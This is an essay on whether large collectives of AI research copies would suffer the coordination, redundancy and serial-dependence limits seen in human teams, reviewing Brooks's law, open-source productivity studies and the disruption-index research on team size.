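# Team size, coordination costs and disruptive research: what they imply for collectives of AI researchers

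## What the comparison between human teams and AI research copies rests on

One question in the debate about artificial intelligence is whether a laboratory that can run a million copies of an AI researcher gets a million researchers' worth of progress. People who doubt that automation will speed up research enormously think that a huge population of AI researchers would achieve far less than its headcount suggests, and they often cite two observations about human teams. Brooks's law, a rule of thumb from software engineering, holds that adding people to a late project makes it later. A 2019 study of citations reported that small teams disrupt science while large teams develop it.

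An agent is an AI model that runs in a loop, using tools and then acting again based on the results. A research copy is one running instance of a model that does research. A collective is a large number of research copies working towards a common goal, in one team or many.

The figure of a million copies is plausible because training a large model takes far more computing power than running one copy, so the chips that trained a model can afterwards run a great many copies. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes a model whose training hardware could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of the non-profit Forethought contrasts such numbers with the present, when perhaps only "double digits" of top human researchers drive the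 biggest innovations in AI. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues from a similar contrast that progress would become much faster.

The dispute is over how much faster research would go. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that "loss and repetition" will grow with the number of agents, and that progress will look more like a straight line than an exponential. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls it a strong assumption that hundreds of thousands or millions of artificial researchers would make a negligible difference. Both could be right, because a million copies might achieve far less than a million researchers would and still speed up research a great deal.

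Growth models of research often calculate the effective research input by raising the number of parallel researchers to a power called the returns exponent. When the exponent is below 1, doubling the researchers less than doubles the input. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* uses 0.6, at which a million times as many researchers supply about 4,000 times the input. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75, which gives about 32,000 times the input. The two results differ about eightfold, and Forethought knows of no good evidence for the exponent, so people understandably turn to the record of human research as a guide.

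### The argument from human groups

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. Human groups lose output per member, or originality, as they grow.
2. Social scientists know the causes of the loss.
3. Research copies share those causes.
4. Therefore a collective of research copies faces the same limit.

Software project records and citation counts bear on premise 1, but even there the facts are disputed. *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (Lin, Yang and Wu, 2026) defends the citation finding against a rival measure that gives the opposite result. Premise 2 draws on organisation theory and on psychology experiments that vary group size. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), which models the economics of firms that can employ both humans and AI, lists three causes: human attention and memory are finite; people cannot fully write down much of what they know, so every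 handover loses something; and each person's career interests can conflict with the group's goal.

The comparison depends most on premise 3, which no fact about people can settle. Jason Gorman, a software developer whom Nielsen (2026) quotes in *The Mythical Agent-Month*, asserts that the growth in lines of communication applies whether team members are human or AI. He is right about the number of possible pairs, which is 15 for six members and 325 for 26. But that number doesn't show how much effort each exchange takes or how many of the pairs need to communicate. O'Reilly's *The Mythical Agent Month* is more tentative and only raises the question of whether swarms of agents will run into the overhead that has plagued software teams for decades.

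On the other side, Imas and colleagues argue that copies "need not share" the human constraints. Copies of one model have identical weights (the numbers learned in training), and one copy can hand another its complete working state, including the whole codebase and every intermediate derivation. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue that researchers with different methods and assumptions often get on badly, but that differences in architecture or training cause no ill feeling between models. These arguments concern what copies could do. Imas and colleagues treat how well copies actually coordinate as an empirical question, and grant that present groups of agents coordinate poorly.

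Even if premise 3 is false, that would not mean collectives scale without limit, because copies may have problems of their own. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a structure that looks the same can work differently among agents than among people. A committee of agents may produce several paraphrases of one view, with no independent evidence behind them, whereas a human committee pools perspectives that its members acquired separately. Experiments that vary the number of agents are therefore especially useful, because they provide evidence about the conclusion without relying on the analogy.

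The premises also don't fully support the conclusion, because "the same limit" could mean the same kind of limit or a limit at the same size. If copies shared only one of the three causes that limit human teams, they might well have a limit that is still far above any size a human organisation has reached.

### Four limits

Discussions of AI research often treat several causes of lost productivity as one. For example, at least four different things could hold back a collective trying to make a small language model train faster.

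Coordination cost is the time or computation spent dividing work, communicating and fitting results together. Suppose one research copy rewrites the code that feeds text to the model, while another changes the rule that adjusts the model's weights. Each change speeds up training on its own, but together they make the run crash, and a third copy has to read both pieces of work to find out why. That extra work is a coordination cost, since it arose only because the project had several contributors.

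Redundancy is work or ideas that repeat what another member has already supplied. If a hundred copies read the same papers and each decides to test the same training schedule, the collective runs a hundred experiments and learns the result of one. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, attributes this loss to a difference between goods and ideas. Doubling everything that goes into making goods at least doubles the goods, but a second copy of the same blueprint is worth almost nothing. *MACC* (2026) raises the same concern about large numbers of agents independently running identical experiments. Some repetition is useful, since a second run can expose a fluke in the first, and *MACC* lists a lack of replication among the faults of human science, but the hundredth run adds very little. More communication would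 reduce the duplication but raise coordination costs. Indiscriminate sharing can also make agents converge too early on one approach, as *AReaL-RSI* (2026) notes in describing a system for running researcher agents in parallel.

Some research steps cannot start until others finish, a constraint called serial dependence, and adding researchers does not remove it. If a full training run takes six hours, every copy that needs the result waits six hours, whether there is one copy or a million. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory whose engineers cannot double its productivity in ten minutes, however many of them there are, because they must go through several successive rounds of identifying, implementing and testing improvements. More chips allow more runs at once, but only faster chips or better methods shorten each run. Technology can loosen the limit. For example, a sufficiently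 accurate simulator of the production line would let the engineers run tests in parallel that they now run one after another. The limit may also tighten as the population grows, because, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests, AI researchers might take the most divisible tasks first and leave less divisible work for each newcomer.

Lost motivation means that each member of a team makes less effort. On a paper with twenty authors, each may check the data a little less carefully because they expect someone else to do it. Private incentives can do damage even when everyone works hard. For example, researchers may withhold results to protect their claim to priority, which *MACC* attributes to the way institutions reward novelty. Of the four limits, this one seems the least likely to carry over to AI. Research copies have no careers, and Trammell presumes that they will not be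 tempted to leave a laboratory and found a competitor. Amodei does list laziness among the behaviours that AI models have shown, but it would make large groups do worse than small ones only if copies made less effort when working with others than when working alone.

Remedies for one limit may do little for another. A shared log of experiments, for example, reduces redundancy but does not shorten a six-hour run. Brooks's law, the best-known generalisation about human projects, already combines two limits. The reference entry *Brooks's law* cites both the overhead of communication and the limited divisibility of tasks, along with Brooks's remark that nine women cannot make a baby in one month. Forethought applies the same remark to its returns exponent, which combines every diminishing return to parallel effort into one figure under the name "stepping on toes". A slowdown in a human project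 is a poor guide to how copies would perform until someone works out how much of it came from each cause. Copies might do much better on a project that stalled over misunderstandings between its members, but might do no better on one that stalled while waiting for test results.

### One large team or a field of many teams

A million research copies could form one vast hierarchy or 200,000 teams of five. Amodei allows for copies that work independently on unrelated tasks and for copies that collaborate as humans do. Singer and Garzino Demo describe arrangements ranging from flat teams to hierarchies to "scientific ecosystems". Flat teams are small groups that share an objective and have no leader. In a hierarchy, a lead agent breaks up a problem, assigns the parts to specialists and assembles the results. In a scientific ecosystem, separate groups put finished work into a common database,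 other groups try to replicate it, and some groups compete.

Citation studies measure team size as the number of authors listed on a paper. This measure is relevant to choosing between five copies and five hundred for a single project, but not to whether a field of 200,000 five-member teams makes more progress than a field of 200 such teams, since papers in both fields would list five authors.

Imas and colleagues use a worked example with invented numbers to show how total output can keep growing even when team size is limited. As a firm grows, output per worker first rises because workers can specialise, then falls because each has more colleagues to keep up with. It peaks at a firm size of 1.75/(1 − *c*) − 1, where *c* is the workers' average coordination score. At a score of 0.75 the best size is six, so twelve programmers produce 57.2 units in one firm but 59.5 in two firms of six. At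 a score of 0.9 the best size is between 16 and 17. As long as the score is below 1, anyone who wants more output can found another firm. Above 1 there is no peak, and a larger firm always produces more per worker.

The outputs of separate teams are harder to add up in research than in business. If two teams discover the same algorithm, they have made only one discovery, whereas two firms that write the same program can both sell it. Splitting a collective into small teams therefore reduces the coordination needed within each team but risks more duplicated work between them. The field also still needs some way to choose directions and pass on results.

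The human evidence on this comes from whole fields, where economists compare the number of researchers with the rate of progress. Progress per researcher may fall because researchers crowd one another or because the remaining problems are harder, and the historical record would look much the same either way. Only crowding would be a reason to expect less from adding copies all at once.

### Amount of work and disruptiveness

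Brooks's law concerns how much work a group finishes and how soon, while the citation studies concern what kind of contribution a paper makes. A paper develops science when it builds on established knowledge, and disrupts science when it clears the way for new ideas. The usual sign of disruption is that later papers cite the paper without citing the earlier work it built on.

*Maintaining the Heterogeneity in the Organization of Software Engineering Research* (2026) gives the example of Representational State Transfer (REST), a set of design principles for large distributed systems such as the web. Roy Fielding and his advisor Dick Taylor developed most of it as a team of two, and larger teams in universities and companies later successfully refined, standardised and scaled it. Lin and colleagues start from the view that scientific progress depends on both kinds of work. A team can have high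 output despite a low disruption score, and a project that runs years late can still overturn its field.

A collective of AI copies might likewise speed up AI progress considerably by finding many small savings in training time, without producing a single disruptive paper. How far that would take a laboratory depends on how much of the remaining progress needs new approaches, which neither Brooks's law nor the citation studies cover.

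Trammell proposes giving increasingly large populations of agents one well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small open-source language model, train more efficiently, and measuring how progress over a fixed period scales with the number of agents. This test would provide direct evidence about the amount of work agents produce, and the fixed period would help separate the effects of crowding from the growing difficulty of the problems. It would provide much less evidence about disruptiveness, because the experimenters would choose both the problem and the measure of progress before the agents started.

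## Brooks's law and the evidence from software projects

Fred Brooks managed the development of OS/360, a large operating system for IBM's mainframe computers. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he explained why hiring more programmers, the natural response to a late project, tends to fail. Managers estimate work in man-months, a unit that treats people and months as interchangeable. Ten people do cost as much in one month as one person costs in ten, but they get as much done only if they can divide the task without having to talk to each other. Brooks thought this was true of picking cotton but not of programming.

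Some tasks cannot be divided because each step depends on the one before it. Much debugging is like this, and Brooks set aside half of a project's schedule for testing but only a sixth for writing code. Newcomers also need training in the technology, the goals and the plan of work, and the effort this takes rises in proportion to their number. People whose parts of the job interact also have to coordinate. If everyone must coordinate with everyone else, *n* people have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links between them. A team of 10 has 45 links, and a team of 50 has 1,225, about 27 times as many.

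Brooks admitted he was "oversimplifying outrageously" when he condensed this argument into his law, which covers only projects that are already late. The law does not imply that large teams achieve less than small ones, or that a project that starts with more people will finish later. Anyone who applies it to a population of AI researchers relies on the broader argument about communication, which needs separate evidence.

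### Does extra staff make a late project later?

In Brooks's example, three people are scheduled to finish a 12-person-month job in four months, but the first month's work takes two. If the planners underestimated only that part, nine person-months remain with two months to go, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them while the other two complete two person-months of work. That leaves five trained people with seven person-months of work and one month to do it. Brooks adds that dividing the job five ways instead of three will waste some finished work and lengthen testing. He concludes that the product will be just as late as if nobody had joined.

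Training time alone does not lead to that conclusion. Five people need 1.4 months to do seven person-months of work, so they would finish about 4.4 months after the start, whereas the original three would finish after five months. The two teams would finish at the same time only if redividing the job added about three person-months of work, and Brooks does not estimate how much it adds.

*Brooks' Law Repealed?* (McConnell, 1999) argues that people blame Brooks's law for delays that really come from bad estimates. McConnell cites a survey in which the average business system overran its original schedule by 120 percent. Suppose a team adds two people in month 11 of a 12-month plan, promises delivery in month 14 and delivers in month 16. Its members will probably blame the newcomers for the two-month delay, even though month 14 was never a sound estimate and nobody knows when the original team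 would have finished. McConnell also thinks Brooks exaggerated how much time training takes, since three people can hardly build enough in two months for a newcomer to need a whole month to learn it.

His most important point is that a late project may have more time left than people think. Most projects, he writes, seem 90 percent complete for the last half of their duration. One that looks three weeks from completion may therefore be six months away, which would give new staff plenty of time to become useful.

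Brooks's own second scenario supports McConnell here. In it, the planners underestimated the whole job as badly as its first part, so 18 person-months of work remain after two months, and the manager adds six people. Even if all three original members stop work for a month to train them, the nine can then do the remaining work by the end of month five. Brooks had no doubt that the enlarged team would finish later than the original three would have alone, which was the end of month eight. For him to be right, reorganisation, testing and communication would have to add more than 27 person-months, over twice the original estimate for the job.

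This calculation assumes that all nine people can find something useful to do. They might not if some tasks have to wait for others, but idle people alone would not make the project later. Adding people delays a project only if it takes time from those who were already productive. McConnell accepts that every project eventually reaches a point where this lost time outweighs the benefit of extra staff, but he disagrees with Brooks about how early that point comes, and so about how often managers are past it. Settling this would require comparing similar late projects, only some of which received extra staff, but Brooks and McConnell argue mainly from experience and worked examples.

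Bertrand Meyer, an emeritus professor of software engineering, is harsher. Writing in Communications of the ACM (2019), he dismisses the law as a description of bad management and prefers what he calls the Shortest Possible Schedule theorem, which goes back to early work by Barry Boehm and to a 2006 book in which McConnell surveyed several studies and cost models. According to the theorem, extra staff can shorten a project's nominal schedule, the optimum produced by a standard cost estimate, by up to 25 percent, and no amount of money can shorten it further. A 12-month project might finish in nine months, but not in eight. Despite the name, Meyer himself describes the theorem as an empirical result, and the underlying studies differ on what a given reduction costs.

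The 25 percent result contradicts a broader claim that Brooks made immediately after stating his law, that no workable schedule uses more people and fewer months. It does not refute the law itself, because it concerns staffing a project with a sound plan, and Meyer grants that Brooks was writing about late projects.

The cap is in one way a bigger problem than Brooks's law for anyone hoping to gain from huge numbers of workers. Good planning can avoid adding people at a bad moment, but the cap would apply however good the planning was. Still, the cap comes from human projects, and it does not show how much of the remaining 75 percent is unavoidable waiting and how much is time spent coordinating, which copies of an AI researcher might well reduce.

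### Communication links and team structure

The reference entry *Brooks's law* expresses the broader argument as two rates of growth: the benefit of extra programmers grows in proportion to their number, while the cost of coordinating and merging their work grows with its square. A toy model with invented numbers shows what this implies. Suppose that each of *n* team members spends a share *c* of their time on each colleague and does useful work in the time that is left. Measured in people's worth of work, the team's output is

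*n*(1 − *c*(*n* − 1)).

If *c* is 0.02, each colleague takes up 48 minutes of a 40-hour week. Output peaks at about 25 people, who together do the work of about 13, and a team of 50 does the work of one. If each link takes a tenth as much time (*c* = 0.002), output peaks at about 250 people, who do the work of about 125. In general, the peak comes at roughly 1/(2*c*) people, who spend about half their time coordinating. A million fully linked research copies would be below the peak only if each link took less than half a millionth of a copy's time, which is under a tenth of a second in a 40-hour week.

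But few organisations link everyone to everyone. Suppose 100 people work in ten groups of ten, with links only between members of the same group and between the ten group leads. The number of links falls from 4,950 to 495. With *c* at 0.02, ordinary members spend 18 percent of their time on links and leads spend 36 percent, so the 100 people do the work of about 80. Without the groups, each person would need 198 percent of their time for links, and the team would get nothing done. If everyone stayed linked but each link took a tenth of the time, the team would also do the work of about 80 people, because output in this model depends only on the total time spent on links.

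The model includes no benefits from communication, so a team whose members never spoke would do best in it. It also assumes that the job divides into ten parts and that only the leads need to communicate across them. If one group's change breaks another group's code, debugging may take up the time saved on links. Links that take less time and better structure both raise the useful size of a team, but structure helps only to the extent that the job can be divided.

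Brooks's remedy in *The Mythical Man-Month* was Harlan Mills's proposal to organise programmers like a surgical team, in which one person operates and the others assist. A chief programmer, the "surgeon", designs, writes, tests and documents the program. A less experienced copilot knows all the code and criticises the design. Eight others support them: an administrator, an editor, two secretaries, a clerk who keeps the technical records, a toolsmith, a tester and an expert on the programming language. The surgeon settles disagreements alone, so the members don't have to negotiate over the design. If 200 people are organised this way, only the 20 surgeons need to make their designs fit together. There are 190 possible links among those 20, compared with 19,900 among all 200 people.

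Brooks wanted this arrangement for the quality of the product as well as for speed. He thought a system's most important property was conceptual integrity, meaning that all its parts follow one set of design ideas. He also thought such a design had to come from one mind or very few. On large systems, he wanted an architect to decide what the system does for its users and other people to work out how to build it.

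Brooks did not think a small team was enough by itself. He calculated that ten people, each 49 times as productive as an ordinary programmer, would still need ten years for a job of 5,000 person-years, and the product might be obsolete by then. His evidence for surgical teams was thin, consisting of one small trial that he said had gone phenomenally well.

### Output and team size in open-source projects

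Better data come from open-source software, where public records show who changed which code and when. Programmers submit their work in commits, which are saved sets of changes. Two groups of researchers at ETH Zurich analysed such records and came to opposite conclusions.

Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum of its Parts?*, studied 164 projects with between 5 and 1,678 contributors. They divided each project's history into five-day windows and compared the number of commits in each window with the number of active developers. On average, commits grew as the number of active developers raised to the power of about 4/3, so twice as many developers produced about 2.5 times as many commits. This growth is called superlinear because the power is above 1; with a power below 1, it would be sublinear.

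They proposed two explanations. One is that contributions prompt further contributions, as when one programmer's change leads another to notice and fix a bug. The other is that a few people make most of the commits, and a larger group is more likely to include one of them. This second effect would raise the group's output without making anyone more productive, and copies of one model would gain little from it, since none is much more capable than the rest. The pattern may also be an effect of timing rather than group size, because more developers may be active in the week before a release and each may do more.

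The other group, around Ingo Scholtes, studied 58 larger projects with more than 580,000 commits by over 30,000 developers. They measured output by the number of characters changed and counted as a team member anyone who had made a commit in the previous 295 days. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Maillart and Sornette, 2016) reports the exponents that Scholtes's group found, which imply that when a team doubled, output fell by 22 percent per developer active that week and by 45 percent per team member. The figures differ only because of who is counted. Someone who made a single change eight months ago is still counted as a team member but adds nothing to this week's output.

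Scholtes's group attributed the superlinear result to measuring output in commits. Programmers in large teams tend to submit their work in smaller pieces to avoid clashing with other people's, so commits per member can rise even as output per member falls. For example, if doubling a team reduced the code each member writes by a fifth and halved the size of a typical commit, commits per member would rise by 60 percent. Maillart and Sornette replied that counting characters has faults too, since a tiny edit that closes a security hole may be worth more than thousands of characters of routine code.

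The choice of output measure explains less of the disagreement than this argument suggests. Scholtes's group also found a decline when they counted commits, which fell by about 15 percent per active developer each time the team doubled in size. Both sides later suggested that the disagreement came from the choice of projects, and Maillart and Sornette conceded that superlinear growth held only up to about 30 to 50 people working at the same time.

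Gut and Goldman (2024), in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, tested that explanation by applying each group's method to the other group's projects. They found that the results depended more on the method than on the projects. They also found a bias in each method and recalculated the results without those biases.

| Method | Projects | Superlinear, original method | Superlinear, bias removed |
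|---|---|---|---|
| Sornette's | Sornette's | 147 of 148 | 134 of 148 |
| Sornette's | Scholtes's | 55 of 58 | 42 of 58 |
| Scholtes's | Sornette's | 29 of 159 | 65 of 150 |
| Scholtes's | Scholtes's | 0 of 58 | 11 of 57 |

Sornette's group had apparently averaged only those 250-day periods in which the relationship between developers and output differed from zero with high statistical confidence. This excluded many of the periods in which extra developers brought no detectable extra output, which count most against a superlinear result. Scholtes's group had included each project's earliest days, when a few founders often upload code they wrote before the project became public, which makes small teams look extraordinarily productive. Gut and Goldman corrected for this by dropping the first 330 days. After both corrections, Sornette's method still yields superlinear growth in about 85 percent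 of all the projects and Scholtes's in about 37 percent, so a large part of the disagreement remains unexplained.

In *Big Data = Big Insights?* (2022), Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues also tried to explain the conflict. Three of the four had written the earlier paper from Scholtes's group, so they were not neutral, but their sample was better. Because most projects on the code-hosting site GitHub are tiny, the researchers sampled across the whole range of team sizes, from 2 to 1,711 members. This gave them 201 projects and 1,188 observations, each covering 42 weeks. They measured output in eight ways, including commits, lines changed and the complexity of the code's branching.

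Output per member fell with team size on all eight measures. The coefficients imply a fall of 13 to 21 percent for each doubling of the team, or 22 to 30 percent after controlling for the number of colleagues whose code each developer edited and the share of edits that developers made to other people's code.

They conjecture that earlier researchers found the opposite because of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. Developers who edit the code of many colleagues tend to produce more, and among smaller teams, the number of colleagues whose code a developer edits rises with team size. A sample of mostly small projects can therefore show output per person rising with team size, even if it falls among projects with similar patterns of collaboration.

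This is plausible, but the adjusted figures may exaggerate the fall. A developer who changes more code will also edit the code of more colleagues, so the number of colleagues is partly a result of high output. I expect the unadjusted figures to be a better guide to what happens as a team grows.

On either set of figures, total output rises with team size. Doubling a team raises output by 58 to 74 percent without the adjustment and by 40 to 56 percent with it, equivalent to returns exponents of 0.66 to 0.80 and 0.48 to 0.64. Growth models of AI research have used exponents of 0.75 and 0.6, which lie within these ranges. This is weak support for those exponents at best, because the amount of code changed in one project is very different from the progress of a research field. But the figures do show that adding people can raise total output a lot even when output per person falls substantially.

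None of these studies tests Brooks's law, since none compares late projects that received extra staff with late projects that did not. In the data of Gote and colleagues, team size alone accounts for at most 11 percent of the variation in output per member, which differs among small teams by a factor of up to about ten thousand. Large, popular projects may also attract many casual contributors, which would lower average output without slowing anyone down, although Scholtes's group still found a decline after excluding people who had made only one commit. It is also unclear from the records how much of a decline comes from coordination and how much from lost motivation.

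Even the software that extracts the records can affect the result. Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025), in *Oops!...I did it again*, repeated three influential studies of software repositories with four extraction tools. The conclusions of two studies held with every tool, but the overall conclusion of the third changed depending on the tool.

Other evidence is mixed. Gut and Goldman describe an analysis of industry projects by Lavazza and colleagues that, in most cases, found no statistically reliable economies or diseconomies of scale. They also describe work by Murić and colleagues on open-source projects with fewer than 20 contributors, where output grew superlinearly with team size, though the effect weakened above ten members. These teams were more productive when a few developers did most of the work with occasional help from the rest. This arrangement resembles a surgical team, and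 the finding is somewhat better evidence for Brooks's remedy than his single trial.

### What would still hold back research copies

Training is the overhead that copying could come closest to eliminating. A new copy of an AI researcher can start from the complete working state of an experienced one, so no experienced member has to stop work to teach it. In Brooks's first scenario, the two newcomers would be productive immediately, and five workers would finish the remaining nine person-months of work in 1.8 months. The project would meet its original four-month deadline if redividing the work took less than one person-month.

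Redividing the work would still take effort. Five copies that start from the same state will all tend to continue with the same task until something assigns them different ones. Someone also has to define the boundaries between the new parts and test the parts together. A full copy of the working state preserves everything the original knew about a half-finished change, which should reduce waste, but it does not make the change easier to split.

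Copies would also still need to communicate, because they share all their context only at the moment of copying. If one copy changes the format in which a program stores its data, the others will not know until they read about it. With a shared log, each copy only has to post a change once, but if every copy reads everything, total reading still grows roughly with the square of the number of copies. If a thousand copies each post one message, they must do 999,000 readings in total. Copies read quickly, which corresponds to a low *c* in the toy model, and they can skip messages that seem irrelevant, at the risk of missing something important.

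A shared codebase doesn't remove the difficulty of working on somebody else's code either. *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (2019), which uses more than 1.2 million commits by over 25,000 developers, points to growing coordination overhead as one cause of falling output in larger teams. Gote and colleagues also found that output was much lower where developers made more of their edits to other people's code. Part of the difficulty for humans may come from unfamiliar habits and styles, and copies of one model would largely share the same ones. But a copy would still need to find out why another copy wrote a file the way it did, and their identical weights would not contain the results of an experiment that the other copy ran an hour earlier.

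Some work must be done in sequence, and adding copies of an AI researcher does not change that. For example, some bugs appear only when the parts of a system run together, and fixing one may reveal the next. In Brooks's rule of thumb, planning and coding take half the schedule and testing takes the other half. If copies reduced planning and coding time to zero but testing took as long as before, the project would still take half its original time.

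## The 2019 finding that small teams disrupt and large teams develop

Sociologists of science use citations to measure whether a team's work changes what other people do next, which commit counts cannot measure. Their best-known result on team size comes from *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019), a Nature study of more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. The study uses a score that two other researchers designed for patents.

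### The disruption index

In *A Dynamic Network Measure of Technological Change*, Funk and Owen-Smith (2017) objected that citation counts measure how much later inventors use an invention but not how they use it. Recombinant DNA broke with earlier methods of finding drugs, while successive improvements in gasoline refining built on the processes before them. Both kinds of invention can attract many citations. Funk and Owen-Smith reasoned that later inventors will cite an invention without its predecessors if it displaces them, but together with them if it improves on them.

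The disruption index (DI) applies this idea by sorting later papers or patents into three groups. For a paper, the groups are:

- *N*<sub>F</sub>, the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references;
- *N*<sub>B</sub>, the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references;
- *N*<sub>R</sub>, the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself.

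The index is then

DI = (*N*<sub>F</sub> − *N*<sub>B</sub>) / (*N*<sub>F</sub> + *N*<sub>B</sub> + *N*<sub>R</sub>).

Suppose six later papers cite a paper but none of its references, four cite both the paper and some of its references, and ten cite only the references. The paper's score is (6 − 4)/(6 + 4 + 10) = 0.1. A paper scores +1 if every later paper counted cites it but none of its references, and −1 if every one cites both.

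The sign of the score depends only on *N*<sub>F</sub> and *N*<sub>B</sub>, but *N*<sub>R</sub> affects its distance from zero. If 90 later papers cited only the references, instead of ten, the score would fall from 0.1 to 0.02, even though citations to the paper itself hadn't changed. Most papers score close to zero. The index also doesn't measure how many citations a paper receives, so a paper with ten can score as high as one with ten thousand. Funk and Owen-Smith offer a separate version that accounts for the number of citations.

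Wu and colleagues illustrate the index with two famous physics papers that have similar numbers of citations. A 1987 paper by Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld introduced a model of self-organised criticality, in which a system drifts by itself into a state where a small disturbance can set off an avalanche of any size. Most papers that cite it do not cite its references, so it scores 0.86. A 1995 paper reported a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter that physicists had predicted 70 years earlier, in a gas of sodium atoms. Papers that cite it almost always cite Bose, Einstein or other predecessors too, so it scores −0.58. The work earned Wolfgang Ketterle a share of a Nobel Prize, so a low score does not imply poor work.

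To check whether the index matches expert opinion, Wu and colleagues asked 20 scholars to name disruptive and developmental papers in their fields. The disruptive papers scored 0.215 on average, in the top 2 percent of all papers, and the developmental ones −0.011, in the bottom 13 percent. The agreement is encouraging, but the researchers had first shown the scholars the two physics papers as examples, so the scholars did not arrive at the distinction independently.

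Another check compared review articles, which summarise earlier research, with the articles they review. The reviews averaged −0.0009, the 46th percentile of all papers, and the reviewed articles averaged 0.0008, the 77th. A difference of 0.0017 on a scale from −1 to +1 spans 31 percentiles. Wu and colleagues present most of their results in percentiles, which can make a very small change in score look large.

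### How far disruption falls as teams grow

In all three kinds of work, the average disruption percentile fell as teams grew.

| Kind of work | Years scored | Number scored | Fall in percentiles from 1 to 50 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal articles | 1954–2014 | 24.2 million | 70 |
| US patents | 2002–2014 | 2.5 million | 30 |
| GitHub software projects | 2011–2014 | 26,900 | 50 |

Wu and colleagues collected over 65 million works but scored only about 27 million, and nine in ten of those were journal articles. The software evidence is especially thin. Programmers do not cite each other's projects, so the researchers counted one project as citing another if one of its core members copied code from the other while working on their own project. On this measure, 69 percent of the scored projects had a DI of exactly 1.

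The patent result depends on whose citations count. Both applicants and patent examiners add citations to a US patent. *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017), an earlier version of the study, shows that for patents from 2009, disruption fell with team size when the researchers used applicants' citations but rose when they used examiners'. They chose applicants' citations because examiners tend to cite competing technologies, whereas applicants cite what they built on. This is a sensible reason, but a result that reverses with the choice of citations is weaker support for a universal pattern.

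For papers, most of the decline in disruption occurs between one and ten authors, a range that covers 98 percent of articles. About 8.6 percent of solo papers are among the most disruptive 5 percent of all papers, compared with 1.4 percent of ten-author papers. For teams larger than ten, the share could fall by at most another 1.4 percentage points, to zero.

The widely repeated claim that solo authors are 72 percent more likely to write a highly disruptive paper comes from comparing the 8.6 percent figure with the 5 percent expected if team size made no difference. Physics World's *Avoid large groups to be a disruptive scientist* (2019) wrongly presents it as a comparison with teams of five.

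Large teams do better on citations. Ten-author papers are 50 percent more likely than this baseline to be among the 5 percent most cited. The difference in disruption between small and large teams is greatest among highly cited papers, so it does not come mainly from solo-authored papers that hardly anyone has read.

### The same scientist in different teams

Wu and colleagues tested whether the relationship might arise because different people work in small and large teams. Across the publications of 88,863 scientists with Google Scholar profiles, each extra author was associated with a DI 0.00027 lower. When they compared each scientist's papers only with that scientist's other papers, the difference was 0.00018, so about two-thirds of the relationship remains when the same person moves between teams of different sizes. The difference hardly changed, at 0.00017, when they also controlled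 for topic, using 100 variables that a neural network derived from titles and abstracts.

The Nature version repeats the comparison on a much larger set of papers and also finds a decline. It uses software to decide which papers with the same author name belong to the same person. The software's precision was 78 percent when checked against a registry of researchers, so some comparisons of "the same author" must involve different people.

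The within-author estimate is that each additional author lowers the expected DI by 0.00018, so going from one author to ten lowers it by about 0.0016. That is almost as large as the gap between review articles and the research they review, and about one-sixtieth of the average score of a Nobel Prize-winning paper (0.10). James Evans, one of the three researchers, told Times Higher Education (*Small research teams produce ‘riskier, more disruptive science’*, 2019) that adding even one member typically makes a visible difference. That may be true in percentiles, but one more co-author hardly changes how later papers cite an average paper. The sixfold difference in the share of highly disruptive papers is better evidence that team size matters.

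The comparison also cannot show that team size causes the difference, because scientists choose their teams to suit their projects. A biologist might write up a speculative idea alone and then join twelve colleagues to run a large trial of an established treatment. The two papers could have the same author and much the same topic, yet the trial would have developed existing work however many people ran it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their topic controls may miss such differences between projects. They nevertheless conclude in the published paper that most of the effect seems to come from team size itself, which is a stronger claim than observations of self-selected teams can support.

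Mirta Galesic of the Santa Fe Institute suggested in The Conversation that an unconventional idea may start with a few people and attract money and collaborators only after it survives early scrutiny. If so, small teams would write the disruptive papers because they work at an earlier stage, and cutting a large team to three people would not make its project more original. To tell this apart from an effect of team size, researchers would have to randomly assign similar projects to teams of different sizes.

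The other checks rule out several simpler explanations. *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025) lists thirteen variables that the 2019 study examined. Disruption fell with team size both in papers without figures, which are more often theoretical, and in papers with figures, so the decline isn't just a result of small teams writing more theory and large teams more empirical work. It also fell among review articles, in every period, and after the researchers removed self-citations. Disruption declined with team size in 86 percent of 10,907 journals. Among 877 Nobel Prize-winning papers, disruptive papers by small teams were nearly three times as common as among other papers from the same journals and years.

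The thirteen variables did not include the length of a paper's reference list. Huang and Xie (2026) argue in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* that this omission largely explains the result. Lin and colleagues dispute their argument.

Engineering and computer science, two of the nine broad fields, were consistent exceptions to the decline. Wu and colleagues point out that researchers in these fields publish mainly at conferences, while the study's database covers only journals. That may well explain the exceptions, but it also means the study has poor evidence about computer science, which includes AI research. Fewer than 1 percent of articles in the database's artificial intelligence journals had more than six authors. Using the finding to predict what large teams of AI researchers would achieve therefore requires extrapolating from other sciences.

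### Older ideas and the cost of failure

Wu and colleagues propose that small and large teams search the literature differently. Small teams cite older and less popular work, while large teams cite recent successes. The 5 percent of papers with the oldest references include 7.2 percent of solo papers and 1.6 percent of ten-author papers. The typical difference is smaller. The researchers' fitted curve for papers from 2010 implies that a team ten times as large cites references about 15 percent younger.

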